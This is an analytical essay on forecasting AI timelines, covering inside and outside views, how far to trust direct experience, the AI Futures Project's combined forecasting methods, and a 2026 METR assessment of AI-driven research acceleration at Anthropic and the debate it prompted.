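Forecasters may treat too many facts as broken legs. The experts in Meehl's comparisons were free to act on unusual facts that the rules left out, and they still rarely won. Either such facts were uncommon, or acting on them caused as many mistakes as it prevented. A fact justifies overriding the rule if it is rare, other people can check it, and it would plainly change the outcome. An impressive new model doesn't qualify because one arrives every few months, so forecasters should include that kind of evidence in the rule itself.

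### Inside and outside views

A related dispute is whether a forecast should start from the details of the case (the inside view) or from how similar cases turned out (the outside view). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members all guessed that they would finish in roughly two years, but the work took eight. A few minutes after making his guess, one member, an expert on school courses, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years.

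The outside view is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which cases are similar. Caplan compared AI with new technologies in general, while someone who extends METR's trend compares the next AI model with earlier ones. Both are outside views, and the narrower comparison would have worked better on Caplan's exam, though that is only one case. A more general reason to prefer it is that earlier models share training methods and builders with the next one, unlike other new technologies such as the Segway.

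The AI Futures Project faced conflicting evidence when a reader asked about revenue in the spring. Straight trend lines put Anthropic at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI at $60 billion. The forecasters found it hard to imagine Anthropic getting so far ahead with less computing power, unless it earned much higher margins or put far fewer resources into its own research. They gave no confident answer. By July the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion, so fast growth had continued, but that total doesn't show how revenue was split between them, which was what the forecasters doubted.

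In Step 3, a forecaster can use both views by taking the starting odds from the outside view, then adjusting them for each detail according to how much more likely that detail is under one hypothesis than the other. The bookkeeper might start from how quickly AI has gone from poor to reliable at earlier office tasks, then adjust because nobody can grade a month-end close automatically.

### How far to trust direct experience

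The best argument for relying on direct experience is that it can detect a change before any test for it exists. Benchmark designers can only measure what they thought of in advance, and they need months to build new tasks, so a forecaster who waits for a new benchmark would miss several months of warning. Users noticed that Claude Code had got worse before Anthropic's own tests detected it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that coding agents' sudden usefulness might be an even bigger shift than METR's measurements showed. Within weeks of making her January forecasts for software, Cotra felt they were much too conservative.

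Noticing a change is easier than judging its size. Cotra's January forecast proved cautious, but she then seems to have overcorrected. Users also report declines that never happened. Personal experience is still useful for spotting possible changes, even though it sometimes gives false alarms. When it suggests a change, the sensible response is to test the new behaviour on many tasks before moving a forecast date by years.

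The argument against relying on direct experience is that it often comes without feedback. A person who never learns the right answer can repeat the same mistake for years while growing more confident. People who spend a thousand hours using chatbots usually don't spend that time checking their predictions about them. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

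A defender can reply that those programmers failed at an especially hard judgement, since nobody can observe how long the same job would have taken without AI. People are much more reliable when reporting what happened, such as whether the accounts balanced, than how much AI helped. The participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, who learned the result of every choice, mostly worked out what the AI was good at. Users could avoid much of the problem by recording their predictions and scoring them.

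Grove and Meehl consider it an evasion to say, as many people would, that one simply uses both experience and statistics. They accept that researchers get ideas from both, but someone who has to predict whether a particular patient will recover must combine the facts one way or the other. If a trend points to 2028 and a forecaster's impression to 2031, the forecaster has to state how much weight each gets before "using both" is a method.

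### An impression that moved a threshold

The AI Futures Project has published two examples of how it combines such evidence. In one, from April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

An impressive model is normally evidence about the level of AI capability, so it isn't obvious why it should change the threshold. It could if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured time horizon implied, because each hour of time horizon would then be worth more than Kokotajlo had assumed, and fewer hours might be enough. This argument would be reasonable, but the update mentions only the model's "impressiveness", so readers can't tell whether he made it.

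Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice. The group had already added Opus 4.6's measured time horizon to its trend. If the model impressed Kokotajlo because it could do long programming tasks, the trend already included much of what he had noticed. The test from step 3 would help. A forecaster who would lower the threshold after an impressive model should be willing to raise it after a disappointing one, and should say by how much before the model comes out.

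The reasons listed for the update include no change by Lifland like Kokotajlo's, but Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's impression may still have had an effect, because Lifland expected a longer wait, so a cut in the doubling time removed more months from it. When a reader suggested that the group's forecasts were fairly sensitive to the general impressiveness of new models, the reply was that this was basically correct. But Kokotajlo listed his change separately from the new measurements, so anyone who distrusts it can put the three years back and recalculate.

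### Three methods that agreed

The group used a more formal approach in its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on time horizons, programmers' uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. For the revenue method, the forecasters noted that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Each forecaster then chose weights for the three methods, and all gave the most weight to uplift.

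A weighted mixture combines forecasts from several methods by taking the weighted average of the chances each gives of reaching the milestone by a given date. Suppose three methods give chances of 60%, 40% and 50% by the end of 2028, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture gives 30% + 12% + 10%, or 52%. Mixing chances is safer than averaging dates. If one method points firmly to 2028 and another to 2036, averaging the dates gives 2032, which neither supports, while a mixture keeps both possibilities and shows a wide range.

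In this case the methods gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues were surprised, and called the agreement a "somewhat encouraging" sign that their forecasts were robust. It offers some protection against error because METR's test tasks, staff reports and company sales are different kinds of data, so a badly designed programming task, for example, can't affect Anthropic's revenue figures.

However, the three methods aren't independent. Each estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) an Automated Coder would require, and the same model then converts that amount into a date. In August, Kokotajlo's median was 15 months away. If effective compute grew a fifth more slowly than the model assumed, the wait would be about 19 months by every method, and the methods would still agree.

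The same people also chose the inputs and tried not to look at the resulting dates while doing so, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift figures. Kokotajlo based his doubling time for uplift partly on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. Their final forecasts, which include personal adjustments to the model's results, differed widely.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
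|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who used the same methods had medians up to 26 months apart, so the results depended a lot on who chose the inputs and made the adjustments. Agreement between methods within one person's forecast can't reveal an error in that person's judgement. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, three methods are worth about 1.25 independent ones by the formula in step 4.

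Kokotajlo's fourth check did not use the model. If progress ran at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He found this convergence interesting too, but he had helped write that scenario, so some of the same beliefs probably went into it.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance by that date, a weakness that the agreement had not revealed. The surprise may partly reflect errors in the new estimate, since METR said that much of its evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

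## The dispute over AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. Forecasters had argued about this all year using staff surveys, code counts and public benchmark scores. METR also had internal records. The assessment surprised the AI Futures Project, and within two weeks several well-known forecasters had moved their dates for automated AI research much earlier.

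### What METR measured

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also read employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Any hands-on impressions of those models therefore came from Anthropic's staff.

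The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from the day when most employees could first use it.

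The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of error. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores would be the better guide to its progress. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the newest scores are probably the least precise.

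### What METR judged

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. This judgement drew on the index, the interviews and evidence that METR couldn't publish. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements about it.

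The share of the speedup due to AI is much more uncertain, because an index of progress doesn't show what caused the progress. METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other explanations remain, such as hiring. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment considered hiring a major cause of the speedup, and one of them ranked it first. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

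Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other AI developers. This reason is plausible, but outsiders can check little beyond the index and must rely on METR's account of much of the rest.

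There are reasons to give METR's judgment some weight. It took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But METR depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work.

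### What Anthropic had told the public in August

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa explains that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

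The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a speedup of 1.3. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had made a related criticism of Anthropic's previous report, which hardly discussed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

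METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the true figure has reached 2. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters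 little to a forecaster, but it matters a lot to a company whose obligations depend on reaching 2.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material. She asked how much AI would have to speed up each researcher to double overall progress, then compared the answer with the speedup that Anthropic's employees report. Her calculation has three steps.

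She starts from the fact that models improve both through more training compute and through better algorithms. The two multiply together, so their growth rates add. AI that helps researchers speeds up only the algorithms, which therefore have to improve by more than the overall speedup. If s is the overall speedup, and r is the old growth rate of training compute divided by that of algorithms, then

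speedup in algorithms = s + r(s − 1)

For a doubling (s = 2), algorithms must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before if training compute used to grow at between half and the full rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra considers this range reasonable but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). If AI adds only labour, doubling output requires four times as much labour and tripling it requires nine times as much, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

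Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace requires ever more labour, and since the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, AI has to supply the difference. Several months of fast progress have already passed, so Cotra guesses that this effect has raised the uplift needed today to about 10, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible.

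The figure of 10 is an uplift in the strong sense described earlier, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12, and finds the two figures surprisingly close.

The match is less impressive when the starting number varies. The next table applies the first two steps to several estimates of the overall speedup, with r between 0.5 and 1. It leaves out the extra allowance for harder ideas.

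| Overall speedup | Speedup in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 (AI's contribution, according to the AI Futures Project) | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 2.8 (top of the index's interval) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 14 to 21 |

METR's published range for the speedup is therefore compatible with an uplift of anywhere from about 3 to about 20. The assumption about computing power matters as much. A 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms would need an uplift of only 3.7 if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21 if it were 0.3. Estimates from earlier in the year also differed widely. Redwood Research's author thought an uplift of about 5.3 would double the pace, while Anthropic's own suggestion implied something like 40. A true uplift of 12 would be more than enough to double the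 pace by Redwood's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's.

It is also unclear what the staff meant by 12, who they were, or what question they were answering. Their April figure of 4 had several possible meanings, and a much larger number leaves more room for misunderstanding. Cotra's calculation shows that a large labour uplift and a doubling of progress can both be true, but it is only weak evidence that either is.

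### The AI Futures Project's new forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published revised forecasts and named the report as their biggest single source. They put the speedup due to AI at a factor of 1.7, close to the 1.72 obtained by counting 80% of the excess over 1 in METR's measurement (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

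The forecasts concern a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A company would reach it when it would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the AI researcher:

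| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
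| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The staff reports give the latest date, but Lifland and colleagues warn that they may be too bullish, and correcting them would make the date later still. Staff reported an uplift of 4 in April and, informally, about 12 in November. The excess over 1 therefore grew from 3 to about 11, which implies a doubling time of just under four months. If staff consistently overstate the excess by a factor of two, the forecast is about four months too early. The forecasters also see a reason to expect an earlier date, because a steady exponential leaves out the further speedup from automation.

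The earliest date, February 2027, needs the most caution. The group got it by keeping only the runs of its model in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Fewer than 4% of runs under Kokotajlo's settings had reached that level, so the model or the measurement may be wrong, and filtering the runs assumes that both are right. The group looked for a mistake in the model but reached no strong conclusion. It got later dates when it also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May.

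The six methods give similar dates, but they aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker support than six separate results would be. Three of them, based on research taste, the capabilities index and the full model, depend on how much progress has sped up. If the speedup turns out to be 1.4 times rather than 1.9, all three dates will move later. The staff reports and the automation chart are different kinds of data, but they also come from Anthropic. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay before she published it, so her analysis and theirs shouldn't count as two separate confirmations of METR's finding.

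### Whether forecasters should have believed the insiders

Mowshowitz, who thought November's large revisions were months late, was mainly surprised that others were surprised. In his view, METR had only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. In a later post, he asked whether readers had needed "three people from METR" to believe the companies.

The public record partly supports him. By June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had stated that AI was already accelerating AI development. In late September, the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Forecasters could therefore have revised their numbers by September at the latest, without waiting for METR.

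His complaint is weaker for the spring. In April, when Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, Redwood Research's author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much in Cotra's strong sense, and guessed 1.55. As a rough check, the AI Futures Project's alternative assumption of a 1.2-fold speedup in May would require a labour uplift of 1.7 to 2.0 by Cotra's first two steps. If that assumption is right, the sceptics were close to the true level in the spring, and the staff had overstated it considerably. The sceptics did not foresee how fast the level would rise.

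Kwa's second-quarter estimate of 2.5, derived from the volume of code, leads to a similar conclusion. Going from 2.5 to 10 by late October would require the excess to double about every two months, a shorter doubling time than any forecasters were using in the summer. Uplift may have grown that quickly, but it is at least as likely that Kwa's figure was too low, Cotra's is too high, or the two measure somewhat different things.

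Insiders' statements also erred in both directions. Staff probably overstated their uplift in April, while the company's public report understated the acceleration in August. Someone who simply believed insiders, or simply discounted them, would therefore have made at least one of these errors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to appear fast, but its safety policy gave it a reason to stay below a factor of two. Neither motive proves that it distorted anything. METR's report was useful because METR had seen the company's data and could have published a lower number.

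Mowshowitz's forecast is more cautious than those of many people who changed their minds. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### The objections

The measured speedup might combine a one-time jump with a smaller lasting change. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. The old rate was about 15.5 points a year. The new rate is 25 points a year if there was a jump and 29 if there wasn't, and after a year the two versions differ by only about three months of progress at the old rate. dprkay still suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for most of 2026 and has recently reached twice that rate.

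The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a deeper objection about Anthropic's automation chart before METR's report appeared, arguing that faster research work may not produce faster progress. In his view, companies can delegate tasks to AI without automating whole processes, and can automate processes without making faster progress. In software, he notes, many teams now have AI write almost all their code and release new versions moderately faster, but it remains unclear how much better off their users are. He also cites evidence that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. If every researcher asks the same few models for ideas, the ideas may become more alike.

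METR's measurement addresses part of this, because it tracks the models Anthropic produced and not the number of tasks Anthropic delegated. Those models improved faster on benchmarks, whatever the cause. But Narayanan's software example is about what users gain, and the assessment offers little evidence on that, since METR is unsure how far the benchmark gains extend to real work. He also predicts that people will keep the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. When he wrote, Anthropic's chart still showed zero at its highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task. METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

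Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with work inside OpenAI and Google supports the same conclusion. The time horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those that either company measured on its own work. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who uses index scores to estimate how long a research project an AI can handle. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because a company can double its pace on a benchmark while its agents still fail at most long, messy projects. For the same reason, METR's factor of two doesn't show that progress towards an unaided month-end close has doubled.

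Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but draws a weaker conclusion about what happens afterwards. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it is superintelligent, requires a feedback loop with three links. Better models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must produce more effective research, and that research must produce better models. Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence only for the first link. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. The doubling doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it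 wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the details.

### What would settle the remaining disagreements

Anthropic could test the explanations for the 1.4 figure by running its own 2024 models and its competitors' models on new, harder benchmarks. If its old models did better than their original scores implied, part of the measured speedup would disappear. To learn how much of the remainder comes from AI, the company could randomly assign some research teams to use an older model for a few weeks. Few researchers would welcome that, and it would slow Anthropic's progress somewhat. An easier step would be to publish its hiring figures and let a second group of evaluators study the unredacted evidence. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena that evidence.

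Agents' benchmark results differ from their performance on messy work, so other kinds of data are needed. Every few months, Anthropic could report how long a task its agents can complete on its own projects, using the same scoring each time. Open-ended tests would also help, such as the CRUX experiment described earlier, in which reviewers rejected both research papers that agents wrote. Repeating it with Anthropic's strongest internal models would show whether agents still abandon good ideas too early.

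It will take longer to establish whether the acceleration is self-reinforcing. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at a steady 29 points a year, it will gain 14.5 points in the next six months. If the pace doubles over the coming year, it will gain about 17. A difference of less than 3 points would be hard to detect, since two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same underlying model differ by more than 1.5. After a full year the gains would be 29 and 42 points, a difference that would be easy to detect. But that comparison won't be possible until November 2027, when, according to most of the AI Futures Project's methods, the superhuman researcher will already exist or be only weeks away.
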